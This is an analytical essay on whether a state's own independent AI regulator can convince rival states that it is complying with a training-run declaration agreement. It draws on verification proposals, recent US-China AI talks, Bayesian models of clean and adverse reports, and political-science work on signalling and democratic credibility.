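# Whether domestic independent regulators can make AI compliance credible to rival states

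## The problem of proving compliance to a rival

Rival states that joined an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would each want to check that the others were complying, a process called verification. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on foreign inspectors, intelligence services or technical devices. A state could also set up a regulator under its own law to check the AI developers on its territory, and publish the findings. It is an open question whether a rival would have reason to believe them, and few authors have addressed it directly.

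### A promise about training runs

Suppose two states each promise to declare every AI training run on their territory that uses more than a stated amount of computation. The promise permits runs above that threshold, provided they are declared. In a training run, a developer passes large amounts of data through a model, using many specialised chips at once, and adjusts the model until it performs well. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations the chips perform. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that computation is a convenient measure because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for the risk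 that the finished system poses.

A state complies with this promise if its declarations are accurate and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task of verification in the same way. To check accuracy, a verifier must confirm that declared models came from the declared runs and have the properties claimed for them. To check completeness, it must confirm that known data centres did no unreported work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

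A state that intends to cheat will do so at whichever of these four points the checks cover worst, so the chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four detection probabilities. If inspectors would spot a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only one time in ten, the state will build the hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues note as an exception that a state might combine small violations at several points. Scher and Thiergart add that several modest clusters, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, might together carry out one large run, and an agreement against large runs would give a cheating state good reason to work that way. A regulator could carefully inspect every declared site and still have little evidence that the declaration was complete.

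### Who could do the checking

A rival state here means one that would lose if the other side cheated and that expects the other side to have reason to cheat. It is harder to satisfy than an ally. As Baker and colleagues observe, a state that restrains itself while its competitor does not may end up at a strategic disadvantage, and a rival that wrongly trusts the other side risks this outcome.

Such a state will look first to its national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and intelligence that it can use without the other side's help. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to whistleblowers, customs records and the tracking of large payments. An infrared image may reveal a data centre by its heat, but it does not show what the chips inside are computing. Outside inspection gets closer to showing this. Inspectors who answer to another state or to an international body might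 count chips, read training records or interview staff on a state's territory, but that state has to let them in. Technical verification uses evidence from hardware, cryptography or sensors rather than a person's word, and most of it still needs years of research.

A domestic regulator is a body set up under a state's own law to check that state's AI developers, public or private. It issues a clean report when it finds that a developer kept the rules, and an adverse report when it finds a breach. Reports from the suspected state's own regulator are not among the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues list, or the six layers of verification in Baker and colleagues. This omission is not a judgement against such reports. Baker and colleagues studied procedures and left aside which organisations should carry them out, and they allow that the verifier might be a government body or a third party.

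Much depends on whether a government that calls its regulator independent means formal or actual independence. Formal independence is legal protection from the government through fixed terms of office, limits on dismissal, a separate budget and powers of the regulator's own. Actual independence is the regulator's record of acting against the wishes of its government or of the firms it regulates. A regulator can have one without the other. A commissioner with a ten-year term may never displease a minister, and an agency that parliament could abolish at any time may have fined the country's most prized company. Formal independence also lasts only as long as the law behind it, and regulators in the United States have already lost much of theirs.

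A regulator is captured when the government or developer it is meant to check controls its findings. From abroad, a captured regulator may look no different from an independent one. A regulator controlled by the developer may hide the company's breach from everyone, including its own government, while one controlled by the government may hide the state's own breach from the rival.

### Two answers, and three kinds of doubt

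The sceptical answer is that rivals will treat any domestic regulator as an arm of its government. For AI, this argument has to be pieced together from general work on verification, where its main premise is common. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, assume that attempts to defeat verification will come from "sophisticated and well-resourced nation-state actors".

A state that wants to cheat also writes its domestic regulator's law, pays its staff, appoints its head and decides which sites are secret. It can get a clean report without bribing anyone, by keeping inspectors away from the building where the undeclared run takes place. The inspectors would then sign the report in good faith. Because the rival would receive a clean report whether the state complied or cheated, it would learn nothing from the report. Visible independence does not solve this, because a minister can pressure the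 regulator in private, and no foreign government can confirm that this did not happen.

Scepticism has some historical support. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, the Biological Weapons Convention had no formal verification protocol, which allowed some states to break it and weakened later attempts to strengthen it.

The opposing answer, also a reconstruction, is that a regulator builds some trust abroad if its independence is visible and its findings are public. Baker and colleagues say that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a cheat has and how loyal they are. By the same reasoning, every inspector, lawyer and judge who handles a regulator's file is one more person whom a cheating government must deceive or silence.

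Publishing reports that name sites, dates and totals also makes lying riskier, because foreign analysts can compare these details with satellite images, chip imports and electricity use, and a false report can later embarrass the regulator. A history of adverse reports, published over the government's objections, is evidence that the regulator does not issue favorable reports automatically. Companies would commit some breaches without their government's knowledge. In those cases, the regulator and the rival state both want the breach found, and the regulator is probably better placed to find it.

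*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches an agreement broadly along these lines, in which the leading AI countries would require an independent safety auditor to approve high-risk training runs in advance. Baker calls this picture optimistic and spends the rest of the study on how states would check on one another.

The favourable answer is only that a domestic regulator can earn some trust from rival states. A sceptic who says "Rivals will not accept a domestic regulator's word" could mean at least three things, and how far they disagree with the favourable answer depends on which they mean.

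- Domestic findings are worthless. A clean report leaves the rival exactly as suspicious as before. This is the boldest claim and the easiest to refute, since a single well-documented case of a rival revising its judgement on the strength of a foreign regulator's finding would count against it. If it is true, a state has no reason to fund a regulator for the sake of reassuring rivals, whatever the benefits at home.
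- Domestic findings are insufficient. They carry weight, but not enough for a rival to accept limits that would hurt it if the other side cheated. Scher and Thiergart come nearest to this position when they ask for agreements that governments can verify "rather than relying on goodwill". Someone who holds it can agree with everything in the favourable answer and still insist on outside inspection.
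- Domestic findings count only once someone else has checked them. Until then a clean report is one more declaration by an interested party. After foreign inspectors have revisited a sample of sites and found the regulator's work sound, the rival may extend credit to the sites that they did not visit.

The view that domestic findings are insufficient to convince a rival is easy to confuse with the view that outside confirmation is necessary. When no outside check is possible, someone who holds the first view would still expect a good regulator to reassure the rival a little, while someone who holds the second would not.

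Nuclear arms control resembles an arrangement in which a state's own findings count once outsiders have checked them. In Baker's account, nearly all states report their nuclear material and facilities, and international inspectors check the reports. Under several treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, also reported their weapons and checked each other's reports with satellites and site visits. The strongest of these systems have no known major failure. An earlier system for policing non-proliferation concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. That failure is a reason to distrust any check confined to declared sites, but not domestic regulators in particular, since the inspectors who missed the hidden facilities were international.

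### A government that judges its own conduct

So far the developer has mostly been a company, overseen by a regulator, with a government somewhat separate from both. The case that domestic regulators can make compliance credible to rivals depends largely on these three having different interests. If the government runs the leading AI project, or directs it closely, those interests merge. Scher and Thiergart expect major future projects to involve states in this way.

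When a government ministry runs the AI project, a clean report is the government's verdict on itself. In an adverse report, officials would be accusing their own defence or science ministry in front of a rival, perhaps using secret information, and the government has a strong motive to prevent that. The argument about companies acting behind the government's back no longer applies either. The rival can rely only on the regulator's record and the number of people who would have to keep quiet about a violation, which secrecy rules reduce.

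Governments can reach this position without owning a laboratory. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in AI talks with Beijing, said in October 2026 that the government's reviews of AI models were voluntary but that the administration reserved the right to step in. In November he told CNBC that the country's best defence against foreign models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). An official in Beijing who reads both remarks could reasonably doubt that Washington would let a regulator embarrass those laboratories. An official in Washington has grounds for the same doubt about China, whose current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

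### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China are the obvious pair for such an agreement, but they have announced nothing like the promise about training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) traces the two governments' on-and-off dialogue to a presidential meeting in San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The planned second round of talks did not go ahead after Donald Trump returned to office, but he and Xi agreed on a new government dialogue in Beijing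 in May 2026.

At their Washington summit in September, the United States and China confirmed a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Both governments' accounts also provided for a further exchange of views by November. An analysis in the defence and foreign policy outlet War on the Rocks (2026) notes that these arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, like the crisis hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. States can easily abandon such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document.

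In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could show each government how the other tests its models, but it would not show whether a particular model had passed or whether developers had submitted all their models for testing. The US broadcaster VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the incident channel was not yet working and that contact still ran largely through senior officials.

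Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding Bessent described ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance. This promise would be harder to check than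 the one about training runs, because a large data centre gives off heat and draws power, whereas no satellite can show whether an officer or a program approved a strike.

Domestic bodies do come into the talks at one point. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that an incident channel would first require each country to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that existing AI safety institutes or new regulators could house the staff. Those bodies would still have to convince the other country. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Washington would want to say it was an accident, but its evidence would presumably come from the company and whichever US body had investigated. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it unclear how either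 government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a 24 November paper by Chinese, American and other authors, sets out approaches to verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

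## How far a regulator's clean report should move a rival

A rival that receives a clean report should ask how likely it was to receive the same report if the other state had cheated. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, the strength of the report as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean report if the state complies divided by the chance of one if it cheats. A ratio of 1 means the report is worthless as evidence, and a ratio well above 1 means the rival should become more confident that the state is complying. The numbers in the model below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AI regulator.

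### A simple model

Suppose the rival starts out 80% sure that the other state is complying, or odds of 4 to 1. It puts the probability that the state's regulator is independent, rather than captured, at q. An independent regulator reports a violation with probability 0.8 when there is one and 0.05 when there isn't. A captured regulator always issues a clean report.

If the state complies, the rival will therefore see a clean report with probability 1 − 0.05q. If the state cheats, the probability is 1 − 0.8q, because the regulator issues an adverse report only if it is independent and finds the violation.

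With q at 0.9, these probabilities are 0.955 and 0.28, and the likelihood ratio is about 3.4. Multiplying the starting odds by that ratio gives 13.6 to 1, so the rival should be about 93% sure of compliance. With q at 0.1, the probabilities are 0.995 and 0.92, the ratio is 1.08, and the rival's confidence in compliance rises only to 81%. The sceptical view that domestic findings are worthless is therefore nearly right when q is 0.1, but not when it is 0.9.

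More clean reports from the same regulator raise the rival's confidence only up to a point. Suppose q is 0.9, the state either complies throughout or cheats throughout, and the regulator's errors are independent from one inspection to the next. Two clean reports raise the rival's confidence that the state is complying to about 96%. It peaks at 97% after four and falls to 94% after twenty. An honest regulator that makes occasional mistakes would probably have raised a false alarm by then, so the spotless record begins to suggest capture. The rival's estimate of the chance of capture has risen from 10% to 28%.

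### Capture that goes with cheating

So far q has been the same whether the state complies or cheats. This makes a clean report look more informative than it is, because a government planning a secret training run has much more reason to pressure its inspectors than one with nothing to hide. Suppose instead that the regulator is independent with probability 0.9 in a state that complies but only 0.3 in a state that cheats. A clean report then raises the rival's belief that the state is complying to just 83%.

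Before reading any report, the rival in this example still thinks the regulator is 78% likely to be independent. If capture were unrelated to cheating, a clean report from that regulator would raise the rival's belief in compliance to 91%. A foreign analyst who rates a regulator's independence in ordinary years could therefore give its clean reports too much weight, because the rival needs to know how the regulator would behave in a year when its government had decided to cheat.

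Legal protection helps most if a government cannot remove it quickly or quietly once it decides to cheat. Rasmusen (2008), in *Biased Experts in a Sender-Receiver Model*, reaches a related result about a biased person who uses an intermediary to collect and pass on information. He does best when he cannot secretly impose his bias on the intermediary, or when he is certain to be caught if he does. A chance of being caught may leave him no better off. If this also holds for governments, a state that wants its regulator believed should want any interference to be plainly visible abroad, and a press that only sometimes uncovers it may not be enough.

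Independence also adds little if the regulator cannot inspect the sites where violations might occur. If q, the probability that the regulator is independent, is again 0.9 in both kinds of state, but the chance of detecting a violation falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because the regulator visits only the declared data centres, a clean report raises the rival's belief that the state is complying to 82%. Restoring the regulator's access would add eleven percentage points to that figure, while making it certain to be independent would add less than half a point.

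| Assumptions | Chance of a clean report if the state complies | Chance if it cheats | Likelihood ratio | Belief in compliance after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.28 | 3.4 | 93% |
| q = 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 87% |
| q = 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 81% |
| q = 0.9 if complying, 0.3 if cheating | 0.955 | 0.76 | 1.26 | 83% |
| q = 0.9, detection cut to 0.2 | 0.955 | 0.82 | 1.16 | 82% |
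| Capture goes with cheating, and detection cut to 0.2 | 0.955 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 80% |

The last row is the sceptic's case in full, and in it the rival learns almost nothing.

### Why an adverse report counts for more

An adverse report reaches the rival with probability 0.8q if the state cheats and 0.05q if it complies, where q is the probability that the regulator is independent. The report is therefore 16 times as likely if the state cheats, whatever the value of q. The rival's belief in compliance falls from 80% to 20%, whether it thought the regulator 90% or 10% likely to be independent.

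The reason is that a captured regulator in this model never issues an adverse report. Once the rival sees one, it knows the regulator was independent, and the only remaining doubt is whether the regulator made a mistake. The value of q affects how often the rival should expect an adverse report, which is 18% of the time when q is 0.9 and 2% when q is 0.1.

The figure of 16 depends on q being the same in complying and cheating states. If cheating states are more likely to have captured regulators, as in the example above, the ratio falls to 5.3, because finding that a regulator is independent is itself a sign that the state is complying. The rival should then put the probability of compliance at 43%. Poor access also weakens adverse reports. With a detection probability of 0.2, the ratio is 4, because real violations produce fewer reports while false alarms are as common as before.

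Political scientists have studied the same asymmetry in advice to leaders. In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) found that a rational decision maker with imperfect advice can reasonably consult advisers who lean towards one answer, even if their advice is no cheaper or more enjoyable to hear. A recommendation that goes against an adviser's known leaning is strong evidence. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger in a proposal. A domestic regulator that publicly accuses its own country's leading AI developer is in much the same position as that adviser.

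People seem to understand this only partly. In an experiment in *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari 2024), 201 Americans guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. In one version, eight of the ten balls were blue, so participants began with the same 80% confidence as the rival in the model. They could consult a "blue" expert, who had a 50% chance of knowing the colour and said "blue" whenever he did not know it. If he said "red", the ball was certainly red. Participants who considered that case still gave blue a 16% chance on average. When the expert had only a 30% chance of knowing the colour, the average was 21%, although "red" was still conclusive.

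Participants handled the expected answer better. When the blue expert said "blue", they put the chance of a blue ball at 87%, close to the correct 89%. With only six blue balls in the urn, they were too trusting and said 82% when the correct figure was 75%. Montanari and Nunnari warn that the comparison is complicated because participants chose which expert to hear. Participants were also not paid for stating their confidence accurately, and foreign ministries may reason differently from volunteers with a dollar at stake. Still, the results suggest that a reader who generally distrusts a regulator may discount its adverse reports too heavily.

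### What the regulator wants

The model assumes that an independent regulator detects violations at a fixed rate and always reports what it finds. But regulators have aims of their own, and a rival should take them into account. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of how someone with private information communicates with someone who must act on it, when the message does not directly affect either one's payoff. The sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reports only which range contains the truth. Under the paper's further assumptions, the message is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

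A government that has made a promise about training runs can say either that it complied or that it did not. If it wants its rival to stay in the agreement, it will prefer to say it complied, whether or not that is true. Its assurance alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it should not change the rival's estimate of whether the government complied. A regulator's clean report is no better as evidence if the regulator shares its government's aims and risks nothing by lying.

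Independence from the government does not fully solve this problem. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, modelled a mediator who tells one party to a dispute how willing its opponent is to fight. The party offers a larger concession when it hears that the opponent will fight, and larger concessions make war less likely. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will therefore always describe the opponent as willing to fight, so the party ignores her. It will believe her only if she favours its interests enough to admit when no concession is needed.

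In Kydd's first example, the Falklands crisis of 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader that Britain would fight for the islands. The warning was true, but Haig had sympathised with the British, and the leader replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In the second, from 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, that NATO might invade. Russia was known to favour Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to the mediators' sympathies, though he acknowledges another explanation, that Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little.

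Kydd's model is about mediators, and its application to regulators here is a reconstruction. If a regulator's head wants the AI agreement to survive and expects one adverse report to end it, she has a reason to keep a violation quiet even if she takes no orders from her government. The rival therefore has a reason to doubt her clean reports. It would more readily believe a regulator who dislikes secret training runs as much as it does. But in Kydd's model, a mediator who favours her listener too strongly will also lie, and a regulator determined to stop all large training runs might likewise exaggerate violations.

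Kydd's later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), examines mediators who try to build trust between two parties, which is closer to the purpose of an AI agreement. If they deal with the parties only once and have no intrinsic commitment to honesty, they are credible only if they care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it, and would not lose too much from conflict. Mediators who are biased towards one side or want only cooperation are ineffective. A regulator that openly served the rival would probably also fail because its own government would stop giving it information.

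A government could still make a clean report more convincing by choosing its regulator with the rival in mind. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert by modelling a policy maker who needs a sceptical parliament to approve a project. She should consult an adviser who shares her leaning if she wants to inform herself, but to persuade a parliament that is sceptical enough, she should pick someone closer to its leaning, because approval from an adviser who dislikes such projects implies larger benefits. If the unknown part of the project's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, approval from an adviser whose leaning adds 0.5 to the value implies that this part averages 0.25, while approval from one whose leaning subtracts 0.5 implies an average of 0.75. By analogy, a clean report signed by a long-standing critic of the AI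 industry should reassure a rival more than one signed by a former AI executive, if both had the same access.

The risk of exposure may also deter a regulator from lying. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic mediators are more credible because the press in their countries is more likely to expose deception, which gives them more to lose by lying. Regulators who answer to courts and a free press may face a similar deterrent. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in the tradition of Crawford and Sobel with older ones in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Publishing figures that outsiders can check can bring a regulator closer to the older models by making it harder to lie, though it can still leave a building off the list.

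The rival will also have its own intelligence service, which is on its side but knows less than the regulator about what happens inside the data centres. The regulator, however, may be biased. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) analyses a leader with this kind of choice and finds that listening to both advisers is not always best. As the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may first drop the friendly adviser to keep the informed one truthful, and later replace the informed one. The first step is of limited use here because a state could hardly promise to ignore its own intelligence service.

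### Staged admissions and claimed disbelief

Because an adverse report carries great weight, a cheating government can have its captured regulator publish something embarrassing but harmless, such as a fine for late paperwork, hoping that the rival will take the regulator for independent. The regulator can then issue a clean report that conceals a secret training run.

Suppose the rival starts with q at 0.5. Suppose also that independent regulators publish minor findings of this kind in 60% of years, that captured regulators stage them in 20%, and that they are equally common in complying and cheating states. After seeing one, the rival should raise q to 0.75, and a later clean report on the main promise will raise its belief in compliance to 91% instead of 87%. But governments that know this will stage more minor findings. Once captured regulators publish them as often as independent ones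 do, the rival can learn nothing about capture from them, and a clean report will again raise its belief in compliance only to 87%.

A small admission can have the same effect outside diplomacy. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) starts from studies in which negative information about a candidate strengthened voters' existing good opinion. The paper describes scenarios in which a model of rational decision-making produces this effect, which others had sometimes attributed to motivated reasoning. A rival that thinks better of a state after reading about a minor breach may therefore be reasoning sensibly, though the state may also be trying to trick it.

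Governments can stage serious findings too. A government might order its regulator to accuse a company that has fallen out of favour, whether or not the company broke the rules. If captured regulators issue such accusations 5% of the time in both complying and cheating states, the likelihood ratio of an adverse report falls from 16 to 14.5 when q is 0.9, and to 2.5 when q is 0.1. A rival should therefore give adverse reports the same weight regardless of the regulator's reputation only if captured regulators never issue them.

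A rival can protect itself by considering how much an adverse finding hurt the government. A government gives up a lot for credibility when a report stops a prized training run or exposes a ministry's own project. The rival should give little weight to a small fine, which does the government little harm.

The rival may be dishonest as well. After reading a clean report, it can be privately 93% sure of compliance and still say publicly that it does not believe the report, because this may win it more intrusive inspections or an excuse to expand its own AI programme. Kydd (2003) describes a similar incentive in bargaining, where states claim to be ready to fight whether or not they are, and will tell a mediator the same thing if they expect her to pass it on.

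Public statements of distrust are therefore poor evidence that a regulator has failed. A rival's actions are better evidence of what it believes, although how real governments judge each other is a separate, largely empirical question. If the rival keeps to its own limits after a clean report while complaining about the regulator, the report may have worked. Such complaints still harm the complying state, and a government that expects them whatever it does has less reason to fund a good regulator.

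### How sure a rival needs to be

Whether 93% is enough depends on how much the rival stands to lose relative to what it stands to gain. Suppose the rival gains from keeping to the agreement if the other side complies, loses if the other side cheats, and neither gains nor loses by leaving. It should stay if the odds of compliance are greater than the loss divided by the gain. That means it needs to be more than 80% sure of compliance if the loss is four times the gain, more than 90% sure if it is nine times, and more than 99% sure if it is 99 times.

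A clean report changes a rival's decision only if it moves the rival across its threshold. With q at 0.9, the report raises the odds from 4 to 13.6. That is enough to keep a rival in the agreement if its possible loss is, say, ten times its gain, whereas without the report it would have left. A rival whose loss equals its gain would have stayed anyway, and one whose loss is thirty times its gain will still leave. With q at 0.1, the odds reach only 4.3, so the report would change very few decisions. Kydd's mediators face the same limit, because nothing they say will change the offer of a party that is already convinced enough that its opponent is strong or weak.

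A rival might accept a regulator's word about minor violations, such as a run slightly larger than declared. A hidden run that gave the other side a lasting military advantage would be far more serious. A rival that is 80% sure there was no such run needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of almost 25 to become 99% sure. A single report from a regulator with a one-in-ten chance of being captured cannot provide that, because its ratio cannot rise above 9.6 even if the regulator detects every violation when it is independent. But if the report has a ratio of 3.4, the rival needs a ratio of only about 7 from satellites, foreign inspectors or technical devices, as long as the same deception would not fool both them and the regulator.

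## Whether rivals notice and believe domestic checks

A likelihood ratio measures how much a report should change a rival's beliefs, but officials in the rival's capital may not read such reports or give them roughly the right weight. The closest evidence is about how states judge one another's threats and promises when a parliament, an opposition party or a free press can contradict the government, so applying it to AI regulators is an extrapolation.

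### The case for open checks

Political scientists developed the argument for independent regulators with investors in mind, not rival states. A government that wants private money to build power stations will promise the builders a fair price for electricity. Once the stations are built, the owners cannot move them, and the government can win votes by cutting the price. Investors who foresee this will not invest. Giandomenico Majone argued in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) and earlier work that a government can avoid this problem by giving the decision to an agency it does not control. The agency's goals must differ from those the government will have later. If the agency merely followed instructions, its promise would be no more credible than the government's.

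Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002) by scoring the formal independence of European regulators. Governments gave more independence to agencies that regulate markets, where investors' confidence matters most. They gave less where many political actors could already block policy changes, perhaps because those obstacles reassured investors by themselves. The study explains why governments create independent agencies but does not measure whether anyone believed those governments as a result.

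A rival state is harder to convince than an investor. An electricity company learns at once if the regulator cuts its price, whereas a rival may never learn of a secret training run. Delegating to an independent regulator mainly helps with promises a government would have to break openly. If the government could break a promise in secret, the rival also needs some reason to think a breach would be discovered.

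Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that states which want only security can usually show it, so they seldom fight each other by mistake. Democracies can do this most easily because foreigners can follow their debates and see who wins. How a state treats its minorities and weaker neighbours provides further evidence of its intentions.

Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, builds on his earlier argument about opposition parties. An opposition party wants to replace the government and gains by exposing an unpopular policy, so a government that threatens war without public support cannot easily hide that lack of support. If the opposition backs the threat, foreign states have more reason to believe it, because a party with a motive to object has chosen not to. This resembles Calvert's point that advice is strong evidence when it goes against the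 adviser's known leaning.

Schultz discusses two related arguments. James Fearon argues that voters punish leaders who make threats and then back down, so democratic leaders avoid empty threats. Eric Siegel argues that a free press gives foreign governments information about a state's forces, aims and internal disagreements, whether or not that state's government wants them to have it.

This applies only partly to AI agreements. An opposition party knows how popular a war would be, but it may not know about a secret training run or want to expose one. If both main parties want their country to stay ahead in AI, neither gains much by revealing that the government cheated a rival state to do so. The opposition's silence is then almost no evidence of compliance. A regulator with the right to enter data centres could learn what the opposition doesn't know, and a law requiring it to publish its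 findings could make up for the lack of a political motive to reveal cheating.

Fearon's argument applies least well to AI compliance. Schultz admits it is unclear why sensible voters would punish a government for bluffing when it makes a threat, since bluffing sometimes works. It is even less clear that they would punish a government for breaking a promise to a rival, and some would probably applaud.

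Any agreement would have to reassure both sides, but Schultz's reasoning gives Washington little reason to believe a Chinese regulator, because China has no legal opposition party and no free press. Jessica Weeks gives a partial answer in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She found that single-party governments signalled their resolve about as well as democracies did, because powerful insiders could remove a leader who backed down. Foreigners must be able to see that the insiders have this power, and rulers who have concentrated control in their own hands lose the advantage.

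### Do targets take democratic threats more seriously?

To test whether openness informs foreigners, Schultz looked at how states respond to threats. In his model, one state demands something from another and threatens force. The target either concedes or resists, and if it resists, the challenger either backs down or fights.

Suppose the disputed object is worth 1 to the target, and let p be the chance that the threat is genuine. The target gets 0 if it concedes, 1 if it resists and the challenger backs down, and w if there is a war. The expected value of resisting is pw + (1 − p), so the target should resist only when this is above zero. If w is −2, for example, the target should concede once it believes the threat is more than one-third likely to be genuine.

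Two views of democracy lead to opposite predictions about how states respond to threats from democracies. If elections mainly make war politically damaging for leaders, democratic threats are more often bluffs, and targets should resist them more. Targets should resist less if open politics mainly reveals what leaders intend, because democracies would then bluff less. Schultz tested how targets respond because the two views do not clearly predict different rates of war for democracies.

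Schultz used records of 1,654 military disputes between 1816 and 1980, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. He counted the target as resisting if it responded with any military action. He classed a state as democratic if it scored above 6 on a scale from −10 to 10, and controlled for the power of each side, shared borders, alliances and the kind of demand.

Outside the two world wars, targets were less likely to respond militarily when a democracy started the dispute. The table gives Schultz's estimates for neighbouring states without an alliance, when the target is not a democracy and the demand concerns the target's policy.

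| Challenger and target | Chance of a military response to a non-democracy | Chance of a military response to a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Major power against major power | 34% | 26% |
| Major power against minor power | 34% | 25% |
| Minor power against major power | 42% | 33% |
| Minor power against minor power | 43% | 34% |

A minor power would get about the same fall of eight or nine percentage points by becoming a major one. The target's type of regime made no measurable difference, so the effect did not depend on democracies trusting each other, which is encouraging for credibility between rivals.

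The result is less certain than it appears in the table. When Schultz included the 250 disputes that took place during the world wars, the estimated effect shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Rivals may pay less attention to one another's domestic politics when the stakes are highest, but Schultz could not establish why the effect weakened. He found that it was not explained by states already being at war.

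Democracies may also choose to challenge states that are likely to give way. To check this, Schultz compared how the same target responded to different challengers, which removes the effect of any lasting tendency to yield. The estimate fell by nearly a third, but that change could be due to chance. The test could not rule out that democracies time their challenges better, or that they choose weaker opponents in ways his other controls missed.

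Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the data behind findings of this kind and judged the evidence surprisingly weak. The usual data sets contain few successful democratic threats and do not properly measure whether a threat worked. Schultz's data, for example, include cases in which a state used force without demanding anything, and he acknowledges that a target that took no military action may have responded in some other way. If a navy seizes a foreign fishing boat and the boat's government only sends a diplomatic protest, the incident counts as a dispute in which the target did not resist, although it is little evidence of whether anyone believed a threat.

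Downes and Sechser then used a newer dataset of explicit military demands made between 1918 and 2001, and found that democracies' demands succeeded no more often than those of other states. This weakens Schultz's result considerably. It does not quite show that foreigners ignore domestic politics, because a target can believe a threat and still refuse to give in. A rival could likewise believe a regulator's report and still leave the agreement for other reasons.

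The argument may still hold for some democracies. Potter and Baum analysed military disputes over a 35-year period and found that democracies differ. Voters learn of a leader's failures abroad only if the country has both widespread media and a robust opposition, and where either is missing, the leader can back down at little risk. If the same is true of regulators, a law that guarantees their independence will not convince a rival unless someone in the country reads their reports and publicly challenges the government over them.

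*Knowing Intentions* (2024), a preprint about ordinary citizens' judgements, argues that democracies can send more credible signals and that people can perceive this advantage, but that it may still go unnoticed. Government analysts should know more about foreign institutions than the average citizen, but they may also be more habitually suspicious.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

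Realists in international relations, who see states as competitors with no authority above them, doubt that domestic checks matter much between great powers. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions. A Belfer Center policy brief drawn from the article argues that because neither the United States nor China can be confident that the other is peaceful, each strengthens its forces and alliances, and the other responds in kind.

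Rosato had earlier disputed the argument about opposition parties, writing that open political competition does not guarantee that a democracy will reveal how determined it is. In a later book, he examines pairs of great powers that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds continuing mistrust and a struggle for advantage in each pair.

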